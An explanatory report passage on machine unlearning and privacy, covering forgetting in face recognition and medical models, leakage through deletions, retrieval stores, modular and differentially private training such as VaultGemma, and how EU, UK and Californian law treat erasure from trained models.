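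Genomes and models are alike only to a degree. A developer can replace a model with a retrained one, but nobody can replace the woman's genome. However, a testing company can find and delete her genotype file, while no engineer can identify the parameters that contain her influence.

### Making a face recogniser forget someone

Removing a person from a model that only chooses from a fixed list of names is fairly easy. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) reports an experiment with a model that recognised 200 people from 400 pictures each. Several methods with access to the other 199 people's pictures easily matched the results of retraining without the removed person.

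A face search engine is harder to change because it compares templates instead of choosing a name. In *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion*, Zakharov (2025) tried to make a model forget ten celebrities at a time. One method, retraining the model with random names on their pictures, cut its accuracy at naming them from 98.2% to zero. But when Zakharov searched a gallery with a picture of one of them, the top match was still the right person 98.17% of the time. The retraining had broken the link between templates and names, but left templates of the same person close together.

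Zakharov then trained the model to push those templates apart. Correct matches became much harder to find overall, but the top match was still right about two-thirds of the time. That is often enough for someone who wants to identify a stranger. Near-duplicate pictures in the dataset partly explain this accuracy.

Retraining a model without someone's pictures wouldn't reliably stop it from recognizing them either. In *Damnatio Memoriae*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 100,000 people and tested it on 1,000 people who weren't in the training data. The model correctly matched 91.2% of pairs of pictures of the same person, with the threshold set so that it would wrongly match two strangers about once in 10,000 comparisons.

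The researchers therefore tried to make the model bad at recognising those 1,000 people. Their most thorough method gives each picture its own target template, nearly at right angles to all the others, and trains the network to produce it. The system then no longer matches two pictures of the same woman. The researchers used about 80% of each person's pictures for this training and kept the rest for testing.

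| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Matches between pictures used for forgetting | 91.2% | 0% |
| Matches between pictures kept for testing | 91.2% | 10.6% |
| Successful searches for people in the original training data | 90.2% | 69.4% |

Forgetting 1,000 people made it much harder to find everyone else. Zakharov's method did less damage in the same tests. It left 12.8% of the test pairs matching, and searches for people in the original training data worked slightly better than before. *CURE* (2025) proposed a way to forget faces without knowing whose they are, which could help a company with unlabelled photographs. Öztürk and colleagues found that CURE reduced successful searches for people in the training data to 13.7%, although they didn't use its published training settings.

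A company can partly undo the forgetting if its old database already groups several pictures of the woman, by averaging their new templates. With the most thorough method, 1% of her other pictures match the template of a single picture, but 27% match the average. With another of the paper's methods, the share rises from 12% to 95%. Öztürk and colleagues conclude that the company also has to delete such grouped templates.

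By the usual definition, this kind of forgetting is the opposite of unlearning. The original model had never trained on the 1,000 people, and it was altered by training it on their photographs to make it fail to recognise them. Anyone who wants this protection has to let the company use their pictures, much like the people who ask Clearview to block their faces.

Ordinary unlearning often needs the deleted data too. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia and Nguyen, 2026) points out that organisations then have to keep data after someone has asked them to delete it. The paper proposes a method that uses other information instead, and reports that a 7-billion-parameter language model unlearned chosen people or things in under eight minutes.

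### Removing patients from medical models

In *Mitigating algorithmic unfairness arising from forgetfulness of medical records*, Chen, Thakur and colleagues (2026) tested five existing unlearning methods by removing 1%, 5% and 10% of the training records from models that predict COVID-19, death in hospital or shock. Their largest dataset covered 215,652 patients from four British hospital groups. After the removals, the models' performance became less equal across ethnic groups and hospitals.

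Small groups may be part of the reason. One of the models was trained to recognise COVID-19 using data from 855 infected patients, only 29 of whom were Black, so what it learned about Black patients with the disease could depend on very few records. If a woman from a small group withdraws her data, the model can still make predictions about her, but they may be less accurate. Chen and colleagues designed a method meant to remove records without harming accuracy or fairness, and report that it reduced the inequality.

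Removing a whole hospital's data can affect a model more than removing one patient's. *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* (Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a model that outlines the prostate on scans. Retraining without the withdrawn data made the model substantially worse on those data, while simple fine-tuning preserved much of its performance. The withdrawn scans presumably shared features that the model couldn't learn from the remaining scans.

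Similar experiments on genomic models are hard to find, but *A unified method to revoke the private data of patients* cites cases in which machine learning methods leaked patients' genetic markers. Retraining could remove a marker that the model memorised from one patient, but not what the model learned from that patient's family. Porter and colleagues suggest certified unlearning for genomic data, but consider it feasible mainly for simpler models.

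### How a deletion can reveal data

Comparing a genetic study's statistics before and after a withdrawal can reveal the departing person's genotype. An auditor or an attacker can also look for deleted records by comparing a neural network before and after unlearning, though this works less precisely. Sometimes an attacker needs only the model after unlearning. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker could often tell which category a developer had removed from image classifiers trained on standard collections of digits, clothes and everyday objects. If the attack also works on a classifier with one category per person, it could reveal who had asked to be removed.

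People whose data remains in the training set can be exposed as well. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested five unlearning methods on six datasets and found that comparing the models before and after unlearning made it easier to detect whose data remained. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) also found that access to both models increased the exposure of retained data.

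*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that even perfect retraining can have the same problem as the approximate methods used in these experiments. Suppose five patients have blood pressures of 120, 125, 130, 135 and 190, and a hospital publishes the median, 130. The patient at 190 leaves, and the hospital correctly recalculates the median of the other four, taking the lower of the two middle values, and publishes 125. The patient who left has now learned the exact blood pressure of someone who stayed.

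The median reveals somebody's exact value even before anyone's data is deleted, so the problem could lie with the median rather than with deletion. Cohen and colleagues therefore construct a task that is safe as long as nothing is deleted. The dataset contains ordinary records and some blank ones. A program estimates the number of blank records, uses that estimate to choose one batch of questions about the ordinary records, and publishes approximate answers. With enough random noise, one batch reveals little about any individual.

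Now suppose an attacker controls the blank records and deletes them one at a time. As the count falls, the retrained program moves from one batch of questions to the next, until the attacker has approximate answers to all of them and can combine these to reconstruct almost the entire dataset. Adding more noise would prevent this only if it made the answers too inaccurate for the task. The attacker needs about 3k blank records per batch, where k is the error the task allows in the count. That number can be tiny compared with the size of the dataset.

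The result shows that proving a model was perfectly retrained does not prove privacy for the people whose data remains. It doesn't mean that a retrained chatbot will leak its training data, because nobody would build this program for an ordinary purpose.

### Two proposed repairs

Checking each published result separately can miss a leak. Suppose a program publishes a random string of digits. When someone deletes a record, the program combines the record with that string, as the bank combined a face code with its key, and publishes the result. Each published string looks random on its own, but anyone with both can recover the deleted record.

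Cohen and colleagues therefore propose a condition that covers the whole series of results. Let A(D) be the first result and y₁ to yₖ the deleted records. There must be a program, Sim, such that

Sim(A(D), y₁, …, yₖ) ≈ (A(D), A(D, y₁), …, A(D, y₁, …, yₖ)).

Sim is given only the first result and the deleted records. If it can imitate all the later results, those results can't have revealed anything new about the people whose records remain.

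For example, the hospital could add noise to the total of the five blood pressures, turning 700 into 712. When the patient at 190 leaves, it subtracts 190 and publishes 522. Anyone who knew the first published total and the deleted value could have calculated the new total themselves, so publishing it reveals nothing more about the other four patients. For a median, the hospital could start with noisy counts of how many patients fall into each range, and subtract patients from those counts as they leave.

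This condition protects only the people who stay. Anyone who sees 712 and 522 still learns that the departing patient's value was 190. Cohen and colleagues accept this risk, arguing that people can decide for themselves whether to take it, but many people who ask for deletion probably don't know about it. A hospital that ignored every deletion request would also meet the condition, because its published results would never change. The condition therefore has to be used together with a deletion requirement.

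*Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) requires future results to meet the standard of exact unlearning and the whole series of results to satisfy differential privacy. This also protects the person whose data is removed.

This makes the results less accurate. For a running total, a standard technique adds separate noise for different blocks of time. After 1,024 steps, each published total contains at most 11 pieces of noise. Since the noise doesn't depend on anyone's data, it keeps no trace of deleted records. Kaplan and colleagues show that totals, some forms of clustering and tables of counts can meet both requirements with about the same error as privacy alone. But when counting how many different values a dataset contains, meeting both can make the error much larger, even if nobody's data is ever deleted. All of these tasks are far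 simpler than training a large neural network.

### Does continued inference wrong the person who left?

People disagree about whether someone who withdraws their data has grounds to complain if the model can still make predictions about them. Bogen and colleagues suggest that such predictions may not be a problem if the person originally objected to data being used without consent. A prediction based on other people's data, used with their consent, doesn't use the woman's record. Her doctor makes the same kind of inference when estimating her risk from studies of other patients.

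The opposing argument is that the woman cares about what others can find out about her. If an insurer refuses to cover her because a model correctly predicts heart disease, it matters little to her whose records the model learned from. California's privacy regulators similarly treat inferences used to build a profile of someone as that person's own information. Bogen and colleagues add that even a false inference about someone's health may violate their privacy.

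The two sides are partly talking about different wrongs. Retraining addresses the complaint that a company used the woman's data without permission, but not the complaint that it judges her by a prediction she never agreed to, which would call for limits on how people use the model. Bogen and colleagues note that a company can delete a stored prediction about her health like any other record, but that suppressing the output may be more appropriate if the model is merely capable of making such a prediction.

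An individual right to deletion seems especially inadequate for genetic data, because many inferences about a person can be drawn from relatives' records. Stanford Law School argues for giving more weight to collective rights and considering privacy at the level of the family. It also recognizes a collective interest in using the data, since genomic models might lead to treatments that save many lives. But a family right would require a way to settle disagreements between relatives, and few families have agreed on one.

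Some communities can make decisions about their data as a group. Porter and colleagues give the example of an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander community that withdraws approval for the use of its data in a model of diabetes risk. The duty to respect that decision might come from a research agreement or a community protocol instead of individual privacy law. The paper connects such claims with Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves.

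People who withdraw their data as a group can limit inference more than one person can alone. In the asthma example, removing one woman's data lowered the prediction from 60.4% to 60%. If all 101 similar women withdrew theirs, the model might instead predict the 10% rate for women in general. That would protect them from an insurer, but it would also mislead a doctor who used the model to decide whom to test. Porter and colleagues warn that a skin cancer model could likewise become worse at diagnosing patients whose skin resembles that of the group that withdrew.

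## Can systems be built so that data can be withdrawn later?

A developer that expects some people to withdraw their data can prepare for it before training. One method, SISA, divides the training data into shards, but it is poorly suited to large language models. The developer can instead keep personal data in a store that the model retrieves from, train a separate module for each data owner, limit how much any single record can affect the parameters, or leave the data out of training.

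### Keeping personal data in a searchable store

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program adds relevant text to a question so that a language model can use text it never trained on. If a doctor asks a hospital's chatbot when a patient last had a blood test, a search program finds the most relevant notes in the hospital's files and passes them to the model, which answers from them. If the hospital later deletes a note, the search can no longer find it, and the model's parameters don't need to change because the model never trained on that note.

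*SILO Language Models* (2023) proposed dividing data this way according to legal risk. The developer trains the parameters on text with little copyright risk and puts riskier text only in the store. The developer can then remove individual items and see which stored texts an answer drew on.

Limited memory language models go further and are designed to keep most facts out of their parameters. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) turned a collection of Wikipedia text into a database of 54.6 million facts, and trained small models to look facts up instead of recalling them. A typical entry has three parts, as in "Geri Halliwell – Famous For – Spice Girls".

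In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) tested whether deletion works in such a model. They deleted a fact under all its known names, then asked the model about it with the database off and again with it on. With the database off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of 12,228 tests, which is strong evidence that its parameters had not stored these facts.

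With the database on, the results depended on what else it contained. With the original database, the model's accuracy fell from about 46% before the deletion to 0.7% after it. With a database that the researchers had filled with related entries, it fell from about 33% to 13.6%. For instance, an entry saying that the US government is based in Washington helps the model name the capital after the entry for the capital is deleted. A hospital would have the same problem if it deleted a woman's notes but kept her husband's, which mention her illness.

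A newer version, *Co-LMLM* (2026), passed TOFU's forgetting test after the researchers removed entries from its store, and it remained as useful on other questions. These models have so far been small. A store also lets a chatbot look up one patient's blood test, but it doesn't teach the model which results, across thousands of patients, tend to come before a heart attack.

### What a deleted entry leaves behind

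Many data stores search by meaning. They hold an embedding of each text and link it to its nearest neighbours so that a search can move quickly from one to the next. Removing an embedding would break these links, so the software often marks it as deleted instead of removing it.

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) put 5,000 Wikipedia texts into ChromaDB, a popular database of this kind, then deleted 500 of them with the normal delete command. Searches no longer returned the deleted texts, but all 500 embeddings were still in the file on disk. The index they tested in FAISS, another widely used program, had no delete function.

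Someone who copies that file, or an old backup of it, can try to turn the embeddings back into text. The researchers recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places from the deleted embeddings of 98 biographies of living people. They recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, probably because their program had not been trained on that kind of writing. Deleted face embeddings could still be matched to the right person out of 158 about 99% of the time, much as a stolen biometric template could be.

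Their remedy is to encrypt the embeddings and destroy the key when someone asks for deletion. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 records, and it should also make copies in back-ups unreadable, unless the back-ups also contain the key. Deleting the key may not destroy it, though, because SQLite, a common database program, can leave a deleted key recoverable from the disk.

Deleting an entry also leaves a subtler trace in the search links. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) points out that the software chose the links between the remaining entries while the deleted entry was still present. A search may therefore take a different route and return different results than it would in an index built without that entry. The operator can fix this by rebuilding the index, which usually takes far less computation than retraining a language model.

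The hospital also has to clear saved answers and logs, which may contain the retrieved notes in full. If it later fine-tunes a model on those logs, a deleted note could end up in the model's parameters.

### Separate modules for separate owners

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed a language model that several organisations can train without showing each other their data:

1. A developer trains a model with 7 billion parameters on public text.
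2. Each organisation takes a copy, freezes the original parameters, and trains an added module on its own data.
3. The developer joins the modules to the public model. A small component called a router decides which modules process each token.
4. If an organisation withdraws, the developer removes its module and its entry in the router.

As with SISA's shards, the other modules can stay as they are when one is removed. When the researchers removed a module trained on news, the model became worse at writing news articles but stayed about as good at other tasks.

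The separation lowers quality somewhat. In a test with public text and three other datasets, the public model scored 36.9 on average, the combined model scored 47.8, and a model trained on all the data together scored 51.5, although that last model used about twice as much computation.

The model scored 47.8 with an optional step that could weaken the guarantee. In this step, the developer tunes the whole router on public texts that resemble each organisation's data, which it picks using a program trained on that data. After an organisation leaves, a trace of its data could remain in the other organisations' router entries. The model scored 46.7 without this step, so a strict guarantee lowers the score by only about one point.

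FlexOlmo lets a hospital withdraw its whole dataset, but removing one patient's data is harder because the hospital would have to retrain its module without her notes. In the experiment, a module was trained on 50 billion tokens and the public model on a trillion, so retraining the module would repeat perhaps a twentieth of the original work, which is still too much to do for every request.

A module can also leak data while it is in use. Shi and colleagues prompted models with the openings of 10,000 documents from a mathematics dataset, ten times each. The combined model reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for a model not trained on them. The researchers recommend differential privacy for modules trained on sensitive data.

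### GRAM and removable subjects

GRAM, the experimental design by AE Studio and Anthropic, divides a model by subject instead of by owner. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp to every layer of a model. When the model trains on a virology text, the virology module always learns from it. Deleting that module afterwards removes most of the model's knowledge specific to virology.

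In a model with 800 million parameters, this worked about as well as never training on the subject, including when an attacker fine-tuned the model on a small sample of the removed material. Training five separately filtered models would have taken five times as much computation. In tests of models with up to 5 billion parameters, the gap between having a module and lacking it grew with model size.

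But GRAM doesn't achieve exact unlearning. In the 800-million-parameter model, the shared parameters also learned from about half of the specialised text, and deleting a module leaves that influence in place. Each module also covers a whole subject, so deleting one to remove a single person's record would remove far too much else. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary, and says the company has not applied GRAM to its production models and may never do so.

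### Limiting a record's influence in advance

Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the standard definition of differential privacy. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and every set S of possible models,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

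This is almost the same inequality as in certified unlearning, but here it compares training with the record and training without it.

The usual method repeats four steps:

1. The program picks a random batch of records and calculates the update that each one calls for.
2. It shrinks any update longer than a limit C to length C. This is called clipping.
3. It adds the clipped updates together, along with random noise in proportion to C.
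4. It divides the total by the number of records and changes the parameters accordingly.

Suppose a model has one parameter, and four records would change it by 1, −2, 1 and 40. With a clipping limit of C = 2, the 40 becomes 2, so the total falls from 40 to 2. If the noise happens to be −1, the total becomes 1, which is divided by the four records to move the parameter by 0.25. Without the fourth record, the total before noise would have been 0 instead of 2. If the noise typically varies by about 3 in either direction, it is hard to tell from the result whether that record was included. Each step still reveals a little, so the developer adds up the leakage over all of training to get ε.

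### When one person has many records

The guarantee covers one record, but a person may contribute many. If someone has k records, the simplest bound for that person rises from ε to kε. Chua and colleagues trained on emails from the energy company Enron, where the median sender had two emails in the training data and one sender had 5,049. At ε = 1 per email, the median sender would have a reasonable guarantee of ε = 2, but the most prolific sender's bound would be ε = 5,049, which is too high to provide meaningful protection. More careful calculations give somewhat lower bounds for this kind of training, but people with more records still get less protection.

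*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) had already raised this problem, since someone who types on a phone can produce thousands of training examples. The solution is to protect all of a person's data together. The program averages the updates from one person's records, caps the size of that average, and then adds noise. By 2022 Google had launched a language model trained on user data with this kind of privacy guarantee, according to *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning* (2022).

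Protecting all of a person's data, rather than single records, makes models less accurate. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on up to ten emails per sender. Its perplexity, which is higher when predictions are worse, was 19.5 without privacy protection. With protection for each sender, it was 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1, where a lower ε means stronger privacy. The developer also has to know who wrote what, which is often impossible for text from the web.

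### VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, was then the largest open language model whose developer had used differential privacy throughout its main training. No larger one seems to have followed. In June 2026, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) still presented it as proof that the technique works at production scale.

VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Someone who starts with even odds on whether a sequence was in the training data can become at most 88% sure. But the technical report *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) notes that a document could appear up to seven times in the data, and that each copy counts separately. For a short document with seven copies, the simple bound is ε = 14, which is almost no guarantee. Longer documents also span several sequences, which weakens their guarantee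 further.

The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, and it never continued with the original text, even approximately. Earlier Gemma models had all memorised a measurable amount of their training text.

The privacy protection made the model much less capable. VaultGemma answered 11.2% of the questions correctly in TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. Sinha and McKenna (2025) put its overall quality at about the level of non-private models from five years earlier in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model.

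They also explain that, under this guarantee, the model essentially doesn't know a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many. This works well for a private letter, but offers little to someone many people have written about. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that differential privacy protects people only as much as withholding their own data would, and secrets often appear in what other people write.

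A model trained with differential privacy may also make up what it failed to learn. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, including some on AI products too recent for its original training, then asked it to write about those products. On average, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 31.6% after fine-tuning with differential privacy at ε = 8. The model had scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so the private version had apparently learned almost nothing about the products, yet it still wrote articles about them.

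### Why this isn't deletion

Differential privacy doesn't delete a person's record. It stays in the dataset, and the developer has already used it to train the model. The guarantee helps a patient who fears a chatbot will reveal her medical notes, but not one who objects to the hospital using them at all. The guarantee also weakens when many people withdraw their data at once. If ε is 0.1 for one person, the simple bound for 100 people is ε = 10.

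In *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) protect data before training and also update the model when someone withdraws. The developer first trains a model on a protected version of the data, for example one in which a program has shuffled ages and postcodes among similar people. The developer saves a copy of this model, then fine-tunes it on the real data to improve its accuracy. When someone withdraws, the developer returns to the saved copy and fine-tunes it on everyone else's real data. The withdrawn record then affects the new model only through its protected version. This takes much less computation than full retraining, but the researchers tested it on tables and images, not on language models.

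### Leaving data out before training

The surest way to avoid having to remove a record from a model is not to train on it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested how well this lasts in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out texts related to biological threats. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. In one version, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents to avoid discarding harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

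The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. That was more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text undid those safeguards, but it didn't improve the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats. This makes sense, because a filtered model has no hidden knowledge to restore, so an attacker has to teach it from the beginning.

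The filtered models did answer questions when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Leaving a woman's data out of training therefore won't stop a chatbot with a search tool from finding a page about her.

The experiment also concerned a hazardous subject, which is easier to filter out than information about a person because texts about pathogens share technical words. A filter for a common name would discard pages about thousands of other people and still miss posts that don't name the person, such as one about "my neighbour with the kidney transplant". The developer also has to know who objects before training starts.

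### Waiting periods and provenance records

A waiting period gives people time to object. For example, a hospital could hold new notes for 90 days before training on them. If 100 patients eventually withdrew and 60 of them did so within the 90 days, the hospital could handle those 60 requests by deleting files. Doctors could still find the notes through a searchable store during the wait, but the model would be about three months out of date.

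A waiting period does little for people who change their minds years later. The volunteers who left UK Biobank after its data appeared for sale had joined long before, and no reasonable waiting period would have covered them. A developer that regularly trains new versions of a model could also check for withdrawals just before training each one, so that a late request takes effect in the next version.

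All of these designs work better with a provenance record, which lists where each item came from, whom it concerns, and which stores, modules and training runs have used it. Roland and colleagues showed the risk of missing records when they removed the subject labels from half of their training data. The filter let the unlabelled texts through, and the resulting models were as good at the supposedly excluded subjects as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. For GRAM the figure was 60%, probably because its modules absorbed many of the unlabelled texts that resembled the labelled ones.

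Keeping track of training data is hard. VaultGemma's developers split long documents and packed short ones together, and a provenance record for such data has to follow each piece. The record also lists people and their data, so the developer needs to protect it.

### One patient's request

Suppose a woman has 12 notes in the hospital's files, each the length of one training sequence. She asks the hospital to withdraw them a year after it built its chatbot.

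| Design | What the hospital does to the chatbot | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Searchable store | Deletes the notes and embeddings, rebuilds the index, clears saved answers and logs | Other patients' notes that mention her |
| Separate modules | Retrains its own module without her notes | Old copies of the module |
| Differential privacy | Leaves the model as it is | A limited influence from all 12 notes |
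| Leaving data out | Nothing, if it never trained on the notes | What the model learned about her elsewhere |

The guarantee from differential privacy depends heavily on whether it protects each patient or each note. If the hospital set ε = 2 for each patient, someone who started out 50% sure that a patient's notes were in the training data could become at most about 88% sure. If it set ε = 2 for each note, the simple bound for a patient with 12 notes would be ε = 24, and the hospital could promise her very little privacy.

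If the hospital had used only a 90-day waiting period, her request would have come too late. The hospital would then have to either retrain the model or leave her notes out of the next version and tell her that the current one still depends on them.

For a chatbot that only looks things up, the store is the best of these designs, because the hospital can act on her request the same day. If the hospital also wants a model to learn from its patients, it could train a separate module with patient-level differential privacy and retrain it every few months without the data of patients who have left. Her notes would then have limited influence on the module until the next retraining, and none on the retrained module.

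## What does the law require of a trained model, and what have regulators enforced?

If the hospital had trained its chatbot on the woman's notes, its legal duties would depend on where it operated. In the European Union, it would have to answer her request within a month, or within three if it told her it needed more time. The law clearly covers the notes in the hospital's files, but regulators disagree about whether it also covers the model's parameters.

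### What Article 17 requires

The right to erasure is Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Britain kept very similar rules after it left the EU. The person needs one of six grounds, which the EDPB lists:

1. The organisation no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected them.
2. The person withdraws consent, and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data.
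3. The person successfully objects to the use of the data, or objects to direct marketing.
4. The organisation processed the data unlawfully.
5. Another law requires the organisation to erase the data.
6. An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

A patient who agreed to let the hospital train on her notes could rely on the second ground. A blogger whose posts a developer copied from the web never gave consent. Developers usually justify such copying by "legitimate interests", a legal basis that lets an organisation use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the person's interests. The blogger can object, and the developer must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds.

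Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier training unlawful. The hospital could therefore reply that it used the notes lawfully and has now deleted them. This is a complete answer if the model's parameters are not personal data. If they are, the hospital is storing the woman's data for as long as it keeps the model, and storage counts as processing under the GDPR.

An organisation can refuse a request to the extent that it needs the data for any of five purposes:

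- freedom of expression and information;
- a legal obligation or a public task;
- public health;
- archiving, research or statistics in certain circumstances;
- legal claims.

The research exception applies only if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Deleting one volunteer's file from a dataset of half a million would rarely do that. Retraining an expensive model every time a volunteer requests erasure might, so a research group could have a better case for keeping the model than for keeping the file.

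None of the exceptions mentions cost, although the drafters considered it in a neighbouring paragraph. That paragraph requires organisations that have published the data to take reasonable steps to tell others about the erasure request, taking account of the available technology and the cost. The duty to erase the data an organisation holds has no such wording, which makes it harder for a developer to argue that retraining is too expensive.

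### Does a language model contain personal data?

Personal data is any information relating to an identifiable person. In July 2024, Hamburg's privacy regulator argued in a discussion paper that large language models do not store any personal data. These models break text into tokens and store numerical relationships between them. The regulator contrasted tokens with identifiers such as an internet address, which can point to a particular user. It also argued that a model can produce a true statement about someone by coincidence, and that extracting training data may take disproportionate effort.

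On this view, people can demand erasure of their data from the training dataset, from what users type into a chatbot and from its answers, but not from the model itself. The Hamburg regulator also concluded that unlawful training doesn't make it unlawful to use the finished model.

The argument about fragments is weak. A compressed medical file also stores text as numbers that mean nothing to a reader, but it still contains medical data because someone can recover the text. Cooper and colleagues regenerated almost an entire Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B, which coincidence can't explain. Hamburg's conclusion is more plausible for a typical private letter, which a model may barely retain.

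The EDPB took a middle position in December 2024. Its Opinion 28/2024, which Ireland's regulator had requested, rejects the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. Such a model counts as anonymous only if both of these are very unlikely:

1. someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model;
2. someone obtains such data by asking the model questions, whether on purpose or by accident.

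When deciding whether a model is anonymous, regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people. The opinion tells them to check how the developer chose and cleaned the data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted attacks, including membership inference. A developer without good records will struggle to show that its model is anonymous.

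Whether a model is anonymous can also depend on who has access to it. A model that only a hospital's staff can use gives attackers fewer opportunities than one whose parameters anyone can download. Some models are plainly not anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate that voice.

The opinion gives no number for "very unlikely". If a chatbot had a one-in-a-billion chance of revealing someone's private address in any conversation, and held 100 million conversations a day, it would do so about once every ten days. Still, a case-by-case test fits the technical evidence better than Hamburg's general rule, because models vary widely in what they memorise.

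In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's highest court ruled in September 2025 that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The comments remained personal data for the Board, which could link the codes to names, but the court held that they might not be personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying who wrote them.

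The reasoning could matter for AI models, although the case wasn't about AI. A hospital that trains a model and keeps the patients' notes could check whether an output describes a particular patient. A clinic that receives only the model's parameters might be unable to. The clinic could then argue that it holds no personal data, even if the hospital does. This argument would fail if the clinic could get a patient's name by asking the model ordinary questions.

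Courts have reached different conclusions on a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained memorised copies of song lyrics. The same month, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy, because its parameters did not store the pictures used to train it. The rulings don't directly conflict, because they involved different models and laws, but the Munich court's reasoning would help someone whose letter a chatbot can reproduce argue that the model contains a copy of it.

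### California writes AI systems into its definition

California's Consumer Privacy Act lets people require a business to delete personal information it collected from them. The business has 45 days to respond and can take another 45 if it needs them. An amendment called AB 1008, in force since January 2025, makes clear that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed files and AI systems capable of outputting personal information.

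This differs from the EDPB's test, which concerns data about people whose records the developer used in training. Consider how each approach would treat a model in three situations:

| Situation | Hamburg | EDPB | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recites a woman's letter when asked | No personal data in the model | Personal data in the model | Personal information |
| It trained on the letter, but nobody can extract anything about her | No personal data in the model | Possibly anonymous | Probably not covered |
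| It never trained on her data, but correctly works out her phone number | No personal data in the model | Outside the test, though the answer is personal data | Possibly covered |

The Californian Act is broadly worded, but its deletion right covers only information that the business collected from the person, so it may not help someone whose details came from another website. The Act also excludes most publicly available information.

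AB 1008 could even encourage suppression. If a filter reliably stops a chatbot from revealing a man's address, the developer could argue that the system as a whole is no longer capable of outputting it. The man could reply that the system is still capable of it if a reworded question gets past the filter. The experiments with reworded questions suggest that this would often happen.

### Must a developer retrain for one person?

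Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, consulted developers and privacy campaigners in 2024. According to its *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, developers mostly argued that retraining a model to erase someone's influence on it would be impractical or technically infeasible. They preferred to handle erasure in the application, particularly by filtering its outputs. Campaigners argued that developing and using a model is unlawful if its developer can't uphold people's rights.

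Privacy International's *PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI* argues that companies shouldn't distribute models, or offer services based on them, until people can adequately exercise their rights. The campaign group considers filters inherently unreliable because they can't anticipate every use. This is a fair description of the technical evidence, but it doesn't show that retraining is the only lawful response. A retrained model can still infer facts about someone or learn them from other people's documents, so a filter that sometimes fails might protect that person better than retraining alone.

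Developers can also point to the rules for search engines. The EU's highest court ruled in 2014 that people can require Google to remove certain links from search results for their names. The original pages stay online and other searches can still find them, so Europe's best-known form of the "right to be forgotten" suppresses information rather than deleting it. In a later case, *GC and Others*, the court decided that search engines' duties regarding sensitive data apply within the limits of their responsibilities, powers and capabilities.

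The EDPB has since drawn on that case for AI in its draft guidelines on web scraping. According to Jameson's *Mind the gap*, the guidelines suggest that a developer who unintentionally collects sensitive data, such as health information, may sometimes escape the strict ban on processing it. The processing must resemble a search engine's activity, the developer must have had genuine difficulty telling beforehand that it would collect such data, and it must take measures to prevent the data from being disseminated.

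The comparison with search engines has limits. A search engine can easily remove a link, which then no longer affects results for that name. A developer may have used the same page to set a language model's parameters, and it continues to profit from that use. Removing links also leaves the publisher responsible for the page, but only the developer can change a commercial model's parameters.

In its general guidance on AI, the ICO notes that some models store training examples by design. A support vector machine, for example, keeps the records nearest the boundary between two groups. If such a model contains someone's data, the ICO says the organisation may have to retrain it without that data or delete the model. The ICO suggests that this need not be prohibitively costly for an organisation with a well-organised system for training and releasing models. That is realistic for a small model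 that retrains in minutes, but much less so for a large language model.

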